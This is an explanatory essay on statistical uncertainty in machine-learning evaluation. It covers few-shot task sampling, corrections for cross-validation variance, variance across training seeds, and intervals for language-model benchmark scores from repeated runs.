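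The explanation also accounts for why the interval barely changes on Omniglot and Quickdraw. All Omniglot classes are the same size. On Quickdraw, 2,000 tasks use about 200,000 images from some 50 test classes, or around 4,000 from each, so no class comes close to running out of images.

The evidence on class sizes is indirect for Fungi (mushroom photographs) and MSCOCO (objects cropped from larger photographs). Common species and objects probably have more images than rare ones. The width of the MSCOCO interval also suggests that its classes are unequal in size. If they were equal, the sampler would have drawn about 1,500 tasks, and the interval would be roughly ±0.49 points. The printed ±0.63 corresponds to about 900 tasks, if scores vary between tasks as much as before. The sampler draws fewer tasks when a few classes are much larger than the rest, because it stops once fewer than five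 classes have enough images left.

Accuracy rises on Fungi and falls on the other two. Changing the weights can raise or lower accuracy, depending on whether the large classes are easier or harder than the small ones.

The four smallest datasets are inconclusive because their open intervals are so wide. One of them, Aircraft, does not quite fit the pattern. Each of its classes has 100 images, yet accuracy falls from 75.79% to 69.90%, slightly more than the open margin of 5.59 points. One such result among nine datasets could easily be due to chance.

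A difference in software is another possible cause. According to the code repository's notes, Lafargue and colleagues changed the sampler to draw only without replacement and ran the standard procedure on the original code. Some other difference between the two versions might have changed the averages, but it would have to affect Fungi, Traffic Signs and MSCOCO while leaving Omniglot and Quickdraw almost unchanged.

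If the explanation is correct, the open and closed intervals estimate different averages when class sizes are unequal. The closed intervals estimate an average in which every class counts equally. The open intervals, which use the disjoint procedure, estimate something closer to an average weighted by class size. The disjoint procedure also groups the largest classes together in the late tasks, so early and late tasks have different mixtures of classes. This violates the interval formula's assumption that scores are identically distributed. Weighting by class size may suit some purposes, such as recognising road signs when they appear in the proportions drivers see on the road, but here it is a side effect of the sampler.

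### What the Traffic Signs images contain

Traffic Signs has the largest change, and its makers described how they built it in *Man vs. Computer* (Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues, 2012). They extracted the images from about ten hours of video that they recorded while driving in Germany. They kept 30 images of each physical sign, taken as the car passed it, and dropped any class with fewer than nine signs. In their chart, each class makes up between about 0.5% and nearly 6% of the images.

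The few-shot experiment appears to use the benchmark's training portion, which is three quarters of the whole. The experiment's image count of 39,252 is 43 higher than the 39,209 training images in Hugging Face's *GTSRB* listing. The dataset has 43 classes, and its publisher, the Institut für Neuroinformatik, notes that each class folder also holds one annotation file. The larger count probably includes those files.

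In this portion, the smallest classes have about 200 images, so each can appear in only ten disjoint tasks, or about 3% of a run of 390. A class with 2,000 images appears in about 26% of the disjoint tasks. Under standard sampling, classes of either size appear in 12% of tasks.

Giving large classes more weight could lower accuracy for two reasons. First, Stallkamp and colleagues point out that some groups of signs look very similar, particularly the speed limits. If these are among the common classes, the model will often have to tell one speed limit from another in the late tasks.

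The other reason is that the small classes contain few physical signs. A class with 210 images shows only seven. When an evaluator randomly draws five support images and one query from that class, there is a 53% chance that at least one support image shows the same sign as the query. The model can then classify the query correctly by matching two pictures of the same sign. In a class with 2,000 images, the chance is about 7%. Small classes may therefore be easier than large ones in standard evaluation, and the disjoint sampler reduces their influence.

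The open interval's margin of 0.92 points is probably too narrow for accuracy on new signs, because it treats tasks that share signs as independent. The sampler never reuses an image, but it puts different images of the same sign into different tasks, and the 39,209 images show only about 1,300 signs. When Stallkamp and colleagues divided the benchmark into training and test sets, they kept all the images of a sign together so that the sets would be independent. An interval for accuracy on new signs would need the same precaution.

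### The reversed verdict

The standard procedure and the disjoint one favoured different models when Lafargue and colleagues compared nearest class centroid on CLIP features with fine-tuned DINO on Traffic Signs. With 600 resampled tasks, DINO was ahead and the closed intervals did not overlap. With disjoint tasks, the models' separate intervals overlapped, so the result was inconclusive. They then ran a paired test on the disjoint tasks, using the difference between the two models' scores on each task, and found CLIP significantly ahead.

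Lafargue and colleagues interpret the reversal to mean that the Traffic Signs dataset happens to favour DINO, although CLIP is better across the whole distribution the dataset was drawn from.

This interpretation has a weakness. The disjoint tasks contain no images from outside the dataset, so they provide no independent evidence about the distribution. If both procedures weighted the classes equally, they would estimate the same difference between the models on the same images. Allowing for data variance would widen the interval around that difference and could make a clear lead inconclusive, but it could not change the sign of the estimate.

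Pairing the scores could not have caused the reversal either. The average of the task-by-task differences equals the difference between the two averages, so a paired test changes the width of the interval but not its centre. The reversal must have come from the change in tasks.

The averages for other versions of the two networks support this conclusion. With fine-tuning, DINO leads CLIP by 84.20% to 83.64% on resampled tasks but trails by 74.93% to 76.69% on disjoint ones. With logistic regression, DINO's lead of 0.64 points becomes a deficit of 1.44. Both networks are less accurate on disjoint tasks, but DINO's accuracy falls by a little over 2 points more than CLIP's in each comparison, or about two standard errors if the four averages are independent.

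Changed class weights could produce this reversal if DINO does relatively well on the small classes and CLIP on the large ones. DINO might, for example, be better at matching different pictures of the same physical sign, which would help it most in classes with few signs. No published result for individual classes confirms this. The reversal could also be due to chance, since the paper reports only one among more than a hundred comparisons.

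Scores for individual tasks would allow a quick first check if someone has saved them in the order the sampler drew the tasks. All the classes are available at the start, and the smallest ones run out of images after about 86 tasks on average, so the first 80 tasks should have nearly equal class weights. If class weights explain the change, logistic regression on CLIP features should average close to 83% on these tasks and noticeably less on the rest. An average over 80 tasks has a margin of about 2.4 points, which is small enough to detect a drop of 6 points but too large to decide which model is better.

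An evaluator would need two larger runs to decide between the explanations for the reversal, both using the standard procedure of returning images after each task. In the first, the evaluator takes the five-class combinations from the disjoint tasks and draws fresh images for each combination many times. In the second, every class is equally likely to be selected. In each run, the evaluator tests both models on the same tasks and can draw as many tasks as needed to make the closed intervals narrow.

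If CLIP leads in the first run and DINO leads in the second, the change in class weights is enough to reverse the ranking, because the runs differ in nothing else. If DINO leads in both, class weights are not the cause, and the original reversal probably came from chance or a difference in the code.

The opposite approach keeps the tasks disjoint and cuts each class to 200 images before sampling, so that all classes are the same size. This leaves at most 86 tasks. Lafargue and colleagues found a correlation of 0.675 between the task scores of two methods on Traffic Signs. With a similar correlation here, the paired interval would be about ±1.9 points, so a 2-point difference between the models would be barely detectable.

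## Do repeated data splits and training seeds miss the same variance?

The few-shot experiments used feature networks that had been trained before any tasks were drawn. A researcher who proposes a new training method also has to account for randomness in training, usually by training repeatedly on new splits of the data or with new seeds.

### Three different accuracies

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 labelled scans and a method for training a classifier on them. It may want to know how accurate the one model it is going to install will be on new scans. The training scans and the seed are then fixed, and only the test scans are random. The usual formula gives a valid interval if the hospital tests the model on scans it kept out of training.

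A researcher studying the method would rather know the average accuracy of the models it produces from fresh sets of 1,000 scans. An interval for that average has to reflect the choice of training and test scans, the seed and, if the method includes one, the search for hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate).

The third target is the method's average accuracy over all the ways of splitting these 1,000 scans into a training set and a test set. Only the splits and seeds vary, so researchers can estimate this average as precisely as their computing budget allows, as they can the average over few-shot tasks from a fixed dataset.

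Schulz-Kümpel, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Constructing Confidence Intervals for "the" Generalization Error*, call the error-rate versions of the first two targets the risk and the expected risk. They point out that people who propose new intervals often do not say which one they mean. The difference between the two is negligible for some simple learners but can be substantial for random forests (averages of many decision trees) with many input features.

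Statistically, the best way to study a training method is to run it on several separate training sets. Williams describes a Toronto group called DELVE that did this in the 1990s, with one common test set. Dividing a limited dataset this way makes each training set very small, so most researchers reuse their data.

### Why the scores from different splits are correlated

Cross-validation is the most popular way to reuse a dataset. In the 10-fold version, the researcher follows these steps.

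1. Divide the items at random into ten equal parts, called folds.
2. Train a model on nine folds and test it on the tenth.
3. Repeat step 2 until every fold has been the test set once.
4. Average the ten scores.

Repeated random splitting instead makes a new split each time, with perhaps 90% of the items for training and 10% for testing. The researcher can make the number of splits $J$ as large as they like.

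The scores are not independent under cross-validation or repeated random splits. In 10-fold cross-validation, any two training sets share eight of their nine folds, and the items used to test one model are also used to train the others. Two random splits can also share test items.

Let each split score have variance $\sigma^2$ over hypothetical datasets, and let any two scores have correlation $\rho$. The average of $J$ scores then has variance

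$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar{A}) = \sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{J}\right)$$

As with few-shot tasks, the variance of the observed scores around their own mean, $S^2$, misses the part they share and estimates only $\sigma^2(1-\rho)$. Dividing one by the other gives

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\bar{A})}{\mathbb{E}[S^2]} = \frac{1}{J} + \frac{\rho}{1-\rho}$$

The usual formula keeps only the $1/J$. Nadeau and Bengio (2003) filled in the other term by setting $\rho$ to the share of the items that each split uses for testing, $n_{\text{test}}/(n_{\text{test}} + n_{\text{train}})$. The corrected standard error is then

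$$S\sqrt{\frac{1}{J} + \frac{n_{\text{test}}}{n_{\text{train}}}}$$

Their value for $\rho$ would be right if changing the training set did not change the model's answers. Two random test sets of 100 items drawn from the same 1,000 share 10 items on average, and in that case the correlation between their average scores would be exactly 0.1.

In practice the training set does make a difference. *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance* (O'Connell and Speiser, 2026) shows when the correction is still exact, apart from terms that become negligible in large datasets. It is exact, for example, when a model is trained to minimise the same loss that the researcher reports, such as logistic regression judged by log loss (the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct answer). In other cases the corrected variance can be too large or too small.

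With 100 random 90/10 splits, $1/J$ is 0.01 and $n_{\text{test}}/n_{\text{train}}$ is 1/9, or 0.111. The square root of their sum is 0.348, compared with 0.1 for the usual formula, so the standard error is about 3.5 times as large.

The table applies this to the hospital's 1,000 scans, assuming 80% accuracy and no effect from the choice of training set. Scores on test sets of 100 scans drawn from this dataset then have a standard deviation of about 3.8 points. The last column shows how often a nominal 95% interval from the usual formula would contain the method's expected accuracy.

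| Random 90/10 splits | Usual standard error, in points | Corrected standard error, in points | Coverage of the usual interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.20 | 1.74 | 85% |
| 100 | 0.38 | 1.32 | 43% |
| 1,000 | 0.12 | 1.27 | 15% |

The corrected standard error cannot fall below 1.26 points, which is the standard error from testing one model on 1,000 independent scans.

Ten-fold cross-validation reaches 1.26 points in this example with ten trained models, because it tests every scan exactly once. Ten random splits leave about 35% of the scans untested and test others several times, which makes the variance 1.9 times as large. O'Connell and Speiser also found that, to a first approximation, the variance of cross-validation does not depend on the number of folds. This contradicts the common claim that more folds increase the variance because the training sets overlap more.

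Some researchers repeat cross-validation with new folds and report the spread of the results. O'Connell and Speiser separate the variance of the average over $R$ repetitions into sampling variance, from the random draw of the dataset, and split noise, from the random assignment of items to folds. Averaging divides only the split noise by $R$. The spread between repetitions estimates only the split noise, which is usually a tiny part of the total variance in a large dataset.

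### Why no formula recovers the missing variance for every dataset

Bengio and Grandvalet (2004) proved that no formula based on the errors from one run of K-fold cross-validation gives an unbiased estimate (one that is right on average) of its variance for every data distribution.

Call the error on item $i$, from the model that did not train on it, $e_i$. All $n$ errors have the same mean $\mu$ and the same variance $\sigma_e^2$. Two errors have covariance $\omega$ if their items are in the same fold and $\gamma$ if they are in different folds. With $b = n/K$ items per fold, the average error has variance

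$$\frac{1}{n}\,\sigma_e^2 + \frac{b-1}{n}\,\omega + \frac{n-b}{n}\,\gamma$$

An unbiased formula would have to be a weighted combination of squares and products of the errors. A squared error has expected value $\sigma_e^2 + \mu^2$, and the product of two errors has expected value $\omega + \mu^2$ within a fold and $\gamma + \mu^2$ between folds. To get the right amounts of $\sigma_e^2$, $\omega$ and $\gamma$, the formula must use the three weights in the expression above, which add up to 1. But the unknown $\mu^2$ cancels only if the weights add up to 0, so no unbiased formula exists.

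As in few-shot evaluation, a researcher with one dataset cannot tell a shift shared by all the errors from a higher mean error. The theorem does not rule out formulas that rely on assumptions about the learning method, or that deliberately make intervals too wide rather than too narrow.

### Intervals that are valid under conditions

Bayle and colleagues (2020) found conditions under which a very simple interval works. As co-author Mackey (2021), in *Cross-validation Confidence Intervals for Test Error*, explains, it is the usual formula applied to the $n$ cross-validation errors as if they were independent, with $\hat{\sigma}$ their standard deviation:

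$$\bar{e} \pm 1.96\,\frac{\hat{\sigma}}{\sqrt{n}}$$

The main condition is that the learning method is stable, meaning that replacing one training item hardly changes the difference between the model's loss on a test item and its average loss. If the variance of the losses stays roughly constant, the mean square of this change must shrink faster than $1/n$. A second condition is that a few extreme losses don't dominate the variance. According to Mackey, methods that become more stable as the training set grows include nearest-neighbour methods, decision trees and some uses of stochastic gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks.

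The interval estimates the average error of the K models trained in that run. Another dataset would produce different models and change the average being estimated, so the interval doesn't need to include the variation between training sets. It can be too narrow for the method's expected error. O'Connell and Speiser measured the gap in a simulation with a simple smoothing method, using the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. A formula that treats the models as fixed left out 45% of the leading variance, which makes the interval about 74% as wide as it should be and reduces its coverage to about 85%.

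Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, found that cross-validation estimates the average performance of models trained on other datasets of the same kind, rather than that of the model trained on the data at hand. Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues caution that one of the theorems behind this finding applies specifically to high-dimensional linear regression. In simulations by Bates and his co-authors, standard confidence intervals missed their target two to three times as often as they should. They credit Frank Harrell with alerting them to cross-validation's poor coverage in high-dimensional logistic regression.

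Their remedy, nested cross-validation, measures the error of cross-validation directly. The researcher sets one fold aside, runs a complete cross-validation on the rest, and compares the result with the average loss on that fold. The squared difference includes the error of the inner cross-validation and the noise in the outer fold. Subtracting an estimate of the noise and averaging over many folds gives the mean squared error that determines the interval's width. With five folds and 200 repetitions, this requires training about 5,000 models.

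### How the intervals perform in tests

Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues compared 13 types of confidence interval on 19 sources of data, 18 of them simulated. They drew 500 datasets of up to 10,000 rows for each combination of source, size and learning method. They used another 100,000 rows from the same source to calculate almost exactly the value each interval should have contained. The experiment used more than 135 years of processor time.

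On datasets of 100 and 500 rows, nested cross-validation and Nadeau and Bengio's conservative-Z method both had accurate coverage with only slightly wide intervals. Conservative-Z repeatedly cuts the dataset into two halves that share no items, runs the random splits on each half, and calculates the standard error from the differences between the two results. These differences include the variance that $S$ misses, for the same reason that disjoint few-shot tasks do. The method is conservative because the variance between halves reflects datasets half the size.

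Testing a single model on 10% of the data also gave reliable coverage, but the intervals were much wider than those from cross-validation or the corrected formula. For each method, coverage was similar whether the target was the risk or the expected risk. No method did well on three sources with properties such as extreme outliers and highly correlated inputs, so the main comparison excludes those sources.

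An interval with the correct variance can still miss the true accuracy if it is centred on the wrong value. Every method that holds out data trains its models on fewer items than the final model will use, so it underestimates the final model's accuracy. One interval in the comparison repeats 2-fold cross-validation five times, so its models train on half the data. With random forests, its coverage was about 90% on small datasets but fell sharply on larger ones, as the interval narrowed around the accuracy of a model trained on half the data.

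In *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, Roth (2026) ran 5-fold cross-validation on about 1,800 public datasets and scored models by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Nominal 95% intervals based on the spread of the five fold scores had 55% coverage with the multiplier 1.96 and 70% with the multiplier from the t-distribution. In a second test with three repetitions, the Nadeau–Bengio correction gave about 76% coverage. Leaving out the division by $\sqrt{5}$, which makes the interval more than twice as wide, gave 87%.

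These figures understate the true coverage. Roth could not generate new data, so he checked each interval against the AUC on the half of the dataset he kept out of the cross-validation. That AUC is about as noisy an estimate as the cross-validation result. With five independent, normally distributed fold scores, a correct t-interval would contain the held-out AUC about 88% of the time. The t-interval's coverage shortfall is therefore probably closer to 18 points than 25.

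Rerunning the entire cross-validation on bootstrap samples did worst of all with decision trees, at 22%. Roth attributes this to the instability of trees. Duplicate rows may also contribute, because a tree can memorise one copy in the training folds and then be tested on another.

### Training seeds

Researchers often train a model with several seeds, which vary the starting weights and the order of the examples, but use the same training and test sets each time. An interval computed from these runs includes none of the variance from the data. The spread between random splits reflects changes in which items are used for training and testing, but only within one dataset.

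Suppose five seeds give accuracies averaging 80% on 1,000 test items, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The interval over seeds is plus or minus 0.6 points, while an interval over items for one of the five models is plus or minus 2.5 points. The first describes the method's average accuracy across seeds when the training and test items stay fixed. The second describes one trained model's accuracy on new items, so it leaves out variation between seeds. Neither includes the effect of a new training set.

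In *CodeLift*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compare ways of rewarding a language model while it learns to fix software. Their method solved 38.3% of 500 test issues, compared with 34.6% for a standard reward, and they support the lead with a bootstrap over issues. The bootstrap does not measure how much either figure would change with a second training run, and averaging eight attempts per issue only reduces the noise in the trained models' answers. Scores recorded late in training ranged from 30.4% to 35.0% for the standard reward and from 35.8% to 36.2% for the new one. The ranges do not overlap, which favours the new method, but the standard reward's scores varied by 4.6 points, more than the 3.7-point lead.

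In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) measured each source of variance separately by training with 200 seeds while holding everything else fixed. To vary the data, they trained on bootstrap samples and tested on the items left out. The five tasks were classifying images, outlining objects in them, judging the sentiment of sentences, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and predicting whether protein fragments bind to an immune molecule. The networks, such as BERT and VGG11, are now far out of date.

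Varying the data had the largest effect. Changing the starting weights or the order of the examples generally produced less than half as much variance. Hyperparameter searches, repeated 20 times for each of three search methods, contributed about as much as the starting weights. On the three classification tasks checked, the data variance was close to what the usual formula predicts from test-set size alone. An interval over seeds therefore left out most of the variance in those experiments.

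The same paper compared two procedures for use when compute is limited. The ideal procedure runs a new hyperparameter search for every measurement, and took 1,070 hours for 100 measurements. Running one search and reusing its settings took 21 hours, but the measurements then share any error specific to that search, and averaging does not remove it. When only the starting weights varied, the average of 100 measurements with reused settings was at most about as precise as the average of two ideal ones. When the data splits, weights and other random choices all varied, it was as precise as the average of between two and 100 ideal ones, depending on the task. Randomising more sources makes the measurements less correlated, so their average is more precise with no extra compute.

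Bouthillier and colleagues also simulated how often researchers would reach the wrong conclusion when comparing two methods. Comparing single runs gave false positives about 10% of the time and missed about 75% of meaningful improvements. They recommend estimating the probability that one method beats the other in a paired run, and accepting an improvement only if there is good evidence that this probability exceeds one half and it is large enough to matter. With 50 runs, this rule gave false positives about 5% of the time and missed about 30% of improvements.

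Those error rates apply to the dataset at hand, because the paper defines its target as the average over splits of one finite dataset. Its standard error for $k$ ideal measurements, $\sigma/\sqrt{k}$, falls to zero as $k$ grows. For new data, this standard error misses the same variance as the uncorrected formula for random splits.

Later work on seeds has the same limitation. *Quantifying Uncertainty and Variability in Machine Learning* (Lehmann and Paromau, 2025) shows how to compute intervals for percentiles of a score from as few as 10 to 25 training runs. In one example, where the seeds control the split into training and test data, the 90% interval for the 90th percentile of the prediction error is 10.8 to 11.2 for a neural network and 9.8 to 10.2 for boosted decision trees. The calculation treats the 25 runs as independent, which is correct only if the dataset is fixed.

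Lehmann and Paromau also train an image classifier with two sets of seeds. One set controls the hyperparameter search, and the other controls data augmentation, which randomly alters the training images. The interval for the 10th percentile of accuracy is 87.0% to 87.3% when the search seeds vary and 86.0% to 86.8% when the augmentation seeds vary. They prefer the model from the search because it is more stable. But the two sets of runs vary different parts of training, so the result may only mean that augmentation adds more variance than the search does.

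Researchers sometimes try several seeds and report only the best score. Roth found that the best of 10 seeds exceeded the AUC obtained without seed selection by 0.016 on average, and the best of 100 by 0.026. Logistic regression gave the same result with every seed, so picking the best one could not inflate its score. The inflation almost vanished on datasets of 5,000 rows or more. An interval around the best score, whether over seeds or over items, does not correct the inflation because its centre is too high.

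## Is the interval about this benchmark or about new questions like it?

Most people who evaluate a language model test one finished model that they did not train, so training seeds and data splits add no variance. The remaining variance comes mainly from which questions the benchmark contains and which answers the model happens to give. Many evaluators now run every question several times and must decide how to turn the repeated answers into an interval.

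### Two accuracies and their variances

Suppose a model answers each of $N$ questions $R$ times, and let $p_i$ be the probability that it answers question $i$ correctly on any one run. Benchmark accuracy is the average of $p_i$ over the $N$ questions. Generalized accuracy, $\mu$, is the average over the population of questions the benchmark represents. The fraction of the $NR$ answers that are correct is an estimate of both, but its error depends on which one it is used to estimate.

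For benchmark accuracy, a repetition would use the same questions and collect new answers. One answer to question $i$, scored 0 or 1, has variance $p_i(1-p_i)$, and the average of $R$ independent answers has variance $p_i(1-p_i)/R$. Let $w$ be the average of $p_i(1-p_i)$ over the questions, which is the average run variance. Adding the $N$ variances and dividing by $N^2$ gives

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar{s} \mid \text{questions}) = \frac{w}{NR}$$

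For generalized accuracy, a repetition would also draw new questions. Let $b$ be the variance of $p_i$ between questions, so that a question's average score has variance $b + w/R$. Miller's formula for repeated answers then becomes

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar{s}) = \frac{b + w/R}{N} = \frac{b}{N} + \frac{w}{NR}$$

The extra term, $b/N$, is the variance of benchmark accuracy around generalized accuracy, and it corresponds to the data variance $d$ in few-shot evaluation. An analyst could not estimate $d$ from the 600 few-shot scores because every task drew on the same images. Here each question is a separate unit with its own score, so a single benchmark is enough to estimate $b$.

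Let $\hat{p}_i$ be the share of runs on which the model got question $i$ right. The estimate of $w$ is the average of $\hat{p}_i(1-\hat{p}_i)$ multiplied by $R/(R-1)$. The factor $R/(R-1)$ is needed because a share computed from only a few runs makes the answers look more consistent than they are. The sample variance of the $\hat{p}_i$, written $s^2$, estimates $b + w/R$, so subtracting the estimate of $w/R$ leaves an estimate of $b$. The interval for generalized accuracy needs only $s^2/N$ and can be computed from a single run, while estimating $w$ for the benchmark accuracy interval takes at least two runs on some of the questions.

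### One hundred questions, five runs each

Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions and the evaluator runs the model five times on each. The model solves half of the questions with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.1. Every question has a run variance of $0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$, so $w = 0.09$. The success probabilities all lie 0.4 from their mean of 0.5, so $b = 0.4^2 = 0.16$.

For benchmark accuracy, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.09/500}$, or 1.34 points, and the 95% interval is the score plus or minus 2.6 points. For generalized accuracy, the standard error is $\sqrt{(0.16 + 0.018)/100}$, or 4.22 points, and the interval is the score plus or minus 8.3 points.

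An analyst might instead pool the 500 answers and apply the usual formula as if they were independent. This gives a standard error of $\sqrt{0.25/500}$, or 2.24 points, and an interval of plus or minus 4.4 points, which is wrong for both targets. For scores of 0 and 1, the variance of a single answer, $\mu(1-\mu)$, equals $b + w$, so pooling gives a squared standard error of $(b+w)/(NR)$. The interval is too narrow for generalized accuracy because pooling divides $b$ by the number of runs as well as the number of questions, although rerunning adds no questions. Pooling would be right for that target if the 500 answers came from 500 different questions. For benchmark accuracy, the interval is too wide because it includes $b$, which does not contribute to the error.

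The next table shows the margins for other numbers of runs on the same 100 questions. Its last column shows how often the pooled interval would contain generalized accuracy.

| Runs per question | Margin for benchmark accuracy, in points | Margin for generalized accuracy, in points | Margin from pooling, in points | Pooled coverage of generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ± 5.9 | ± 9.8 | ± 9.8 | 95% |
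| 5 | ± 2.6 | ± 8.3 | ± 4.4 | 70% |
| 20 | ± 1.3 | ± 7.9 | ± 2.2 | 41% |
| 100 | ± 0.6 | ± 7.9 | ± 1.0 | 19% |

With one run per question, pooling changes nothing, and the usual formula is valid for generalized accuracy. If an evaluator adds runs but keeps the same formula, the interval gets worse with each added run.

### Sixteen models on 99 programming problems

In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured both parts of the variance for 16 language models on programming problems from LeetCode, a website for practising coding. They took the 100 newest free problems in March 2026 and later dropped one because some requests for it returned no response. Each model attempted each problem five times with a detailed prompt and five times with a minimal one, for a total of 15,840 attempts. LeetCode's judge ran the programs against hidden tests and accepted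 or rejected them. Newer models have since overtaken those tested, which included GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The table gives some of the intervals for the detailed prompt. The widths run from one end of the interval to the other, so they are twice the margins in the previous table.

| Model | Problems solved | Width for these 99 problems, in points | Width from pooling, in points | Width for new problems, in points |
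|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.7% | 3.5 | 6.0 | 11.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81.2% | 4.4 | 6.9 | 13.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 59.6% | 4.1 | 8.6 | 18.2 |
| Qwen-Turbo | 34.7% | 1.9 | 8.4 | 18.6 |

Two of the 16 models had inconsistent settings, so the summary figures cover the other 14. The pooled interval was too narrow for new problems by a median factor of 2.05, with little difference between models. It was too wide for the 99 problems by a median factor of 1.96, with a range of 1.55 to 4.50 across models. The factor was largest for Qwen-Turbo, which consistently passed or consistently failed nearly every problem. Its run variance was so small that five runs determined its accuracy on these problems to within about a point.

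Zhou and colleagues checked the procedures on simulated data with variances matched to three of the models. Nominal 95% pooled intervals contained generalized accuracy in only 60% to 72% of simulated datasets, and benchmark accuracy in practically all of them. Intervals from a bootstrap that redraws whole problems, keeping each problem's five results together, contained generalized accuracy 93.5% to 94.8% of the time. The interval based on $w/(NR)$ contained benchmark accuracy 91% to 94.5% of the time. Its coverage was lowest in the simulation based on Qwen-Turbo, probably because so few problems had mixed results that $w$ was hard to estimate.

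They also tested whether the data could distinguish models next to each other in the ranking. After accounting for uncertainty from the choice of problems, they could not distinguish 12 of the 15 adjacent pairs at the 95% level, including every pair among the top three models. The other three pairs had gaps of 6.9 to 8.3 points.

Pooling would not have ranked adjacent models more decisively, although Zhou and colleagues present this result as a leaderboard collapsing under correct intervals. If an analyst tests each adjacent pair with the pooled standard errors, as if the models had answered different problems, the same three pairs can be told apart. Ignoring the shared problems widens the interval for a difference, and in this dataset that roughly cancels the narrowing from pooling.

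Changing the target makes much more difference. If the question is which model does better on these 99 problems, only run variance matters. Runs of different models are independent, so the standard error of a difference is $\sqrt{(w_1 + w_2)/495}$. With the run variances that Zhou and colleagues published, nine of the 15 adjacent pairs differ by more than 1.96 standard errors, although one only just does. Qwen-Plus solved 63.6% and GPT-4.1 59.6%, a gap of 2.7 standard errors for the 99 problems that is unresolved for new ones. Even on the 99 problems, neither adjacent pair among the top three models differs by more than 1.96 standard errors, although first and third place differ by about 2.0.

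### What repetition can buy

Unlimited runs would reduce the variance for benchmark accuracy to zero, but for generalized accuracy they would leave $b/N$. Compared with one run per question, repetition can therefore cut the variance by at most a factor of

$$\frac{b + w}{b} = 1 + \frac{w}{b}$$

In the 100-question example this factor is 1.56, so repeated runs can narrow the interval by at most 20%. In Miller's example, where success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the factor is 3, and repeated runs could narrow the interval by up to 42%.

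Repetition narrows the interval much less for the programming models than in Miller's example. The factor had a median of 1.34 and ranged from 1.05 to 1.71, so unlimited repetition would narrow the interval by 14% for the median model and by 23% at most. Repetition only helps on problems where a model's results vary between attempts, and on average the models passed all five attempts or failed all five on about 80% of the problems.

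The intervals could have been 19% to 23% narrower for the four models that solved more than 80% of the problems, compared with 2% to 7% for the three weakest. The possible reduction also depends on temperature, the setting that controls how much a model's answers vary. Zhou and colleagues set it to 0.3 where they could, which is lower than in many experiments with repeated sampling. They caution that the possible reduction would probably be different at a higher temperature or on a benchmark with more problems of medium difficulty.

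Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce run variance, because this may only move the variance from $w$ to $b$. Suppose a model answers true-or-false questions and its success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature zero it always picks the more likely answer, so probabilities above one half become 1 and those below become 0. Run variance disappears, but $b$ triples from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance for a single answer stays at 1/4, and repetition can no longer reduce it. Lowering the temperature can also change the accuracy itself. If the probabilities are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, accuracy rises from 67% to 75% at temperature zero, so the evaluator has measured a different quantity.

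New questions reduce both parts of the variance, but someone has to write and check them. Let a question cost $c_q$ to produce and a run cost $c_r$. A budget $B$ then pays for $N = B/(c_q + Rc_r)$ questions, and the variance for generalized accuracy is

$$\frac{(b + w/R)(c_q + Rc_r)}{B}$$

Multiplying out the brackets leaves two terms that depend on $R$: $bc_rR$, which grows with the number of runs, and $wc_q/R$, which shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

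$$R^* = \sqrt{\frac{w\,c_q}{b\,c_r}}$$

With the median variances in the programming data, a second run per question is worth considering only when a question costs more than about 3.5 times as much as a run. Five runs are optimal when a question costs about 88 times as much. The exact number of runs matters little, because if a question actually cost a tenth of that, five runs would make the interval only 9% wider than the best choice would. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the main reason to repeat runs on this benchmark is to learn $w$ and $b$, and they recommend a pilot with two or three runs per problem.

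### Error bars from reruns alone

Some evaluators run a benchmark several times and base the error bar on the spread of the scores. The questions are the same in every run, so the spread reflects only run variance. In the 100-question example, the five run scores would have a standard deviation of about 3 points. Dividing by $\sqrt{5}$ gives a standard error of 1.34 points, which matches the one already found for benchmark accuracy and is less than a third of the standard error for generalized accuracy.

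*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* illustrates the omission with 100 true-or-false questions. One model gets 50 right and another gets 52, and each gives the same answers on every run. Error bars computed from reruns would therefore be zero, but a new set of 100 questions would typically change each model's count by about five.

The same paper says the intervals published with Terminal-Bench, a test of how well AI agents carry out tasks at a computer's command line, are calculated incorrectly because they are based on reruns. That criticism is fair if readers take the scores as a measure of general command-line ability, particularly since the benchmark has fewer than 100 tasks. If readers only want to know accuracy on Terminal-Bench's own tasks, the intervals are for the right quantity. A graph of benchmark scores during training also doesn't show how much the scores would vary with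 different questions, because every point comes from the same ones.

Even for benchmark accuracy, the spread of a few run scores gives a poor estimate of the standard error. With 100 questions that the model answers correctly half the time, a standard error based on five run scores is typically off by about a third. Estimating $w$ from the five answers to each question and averaging over the questions reduces the typical error to less than 2%, with no additional runs.

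### Modelling the questions

In February 2026, NIST published its full technical report on the two accuracies, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues). The report evaluates 22 leading language models on GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge questions in several languages). It compares plain averages with generalized linear mixed models, which are common in other fields but rare in AI evaluation.

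A mixed model describes how the success probabilities arise instead of only averaging the results. In a simple version, each language model $j$ has an ability $a_j$ and each question $i$ has a difficulty $u_i$:

$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1 - p_{ij}} = a_j - u_i$$

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer, which can take any value while the probability stays between 0 and 1. The abilities are fixed effects because the analyst wants to know about these particular language models. The difficulties are random effects, which we assume are drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and unknown spread. Software estimates the abilities and the spread that best explain all the answers.

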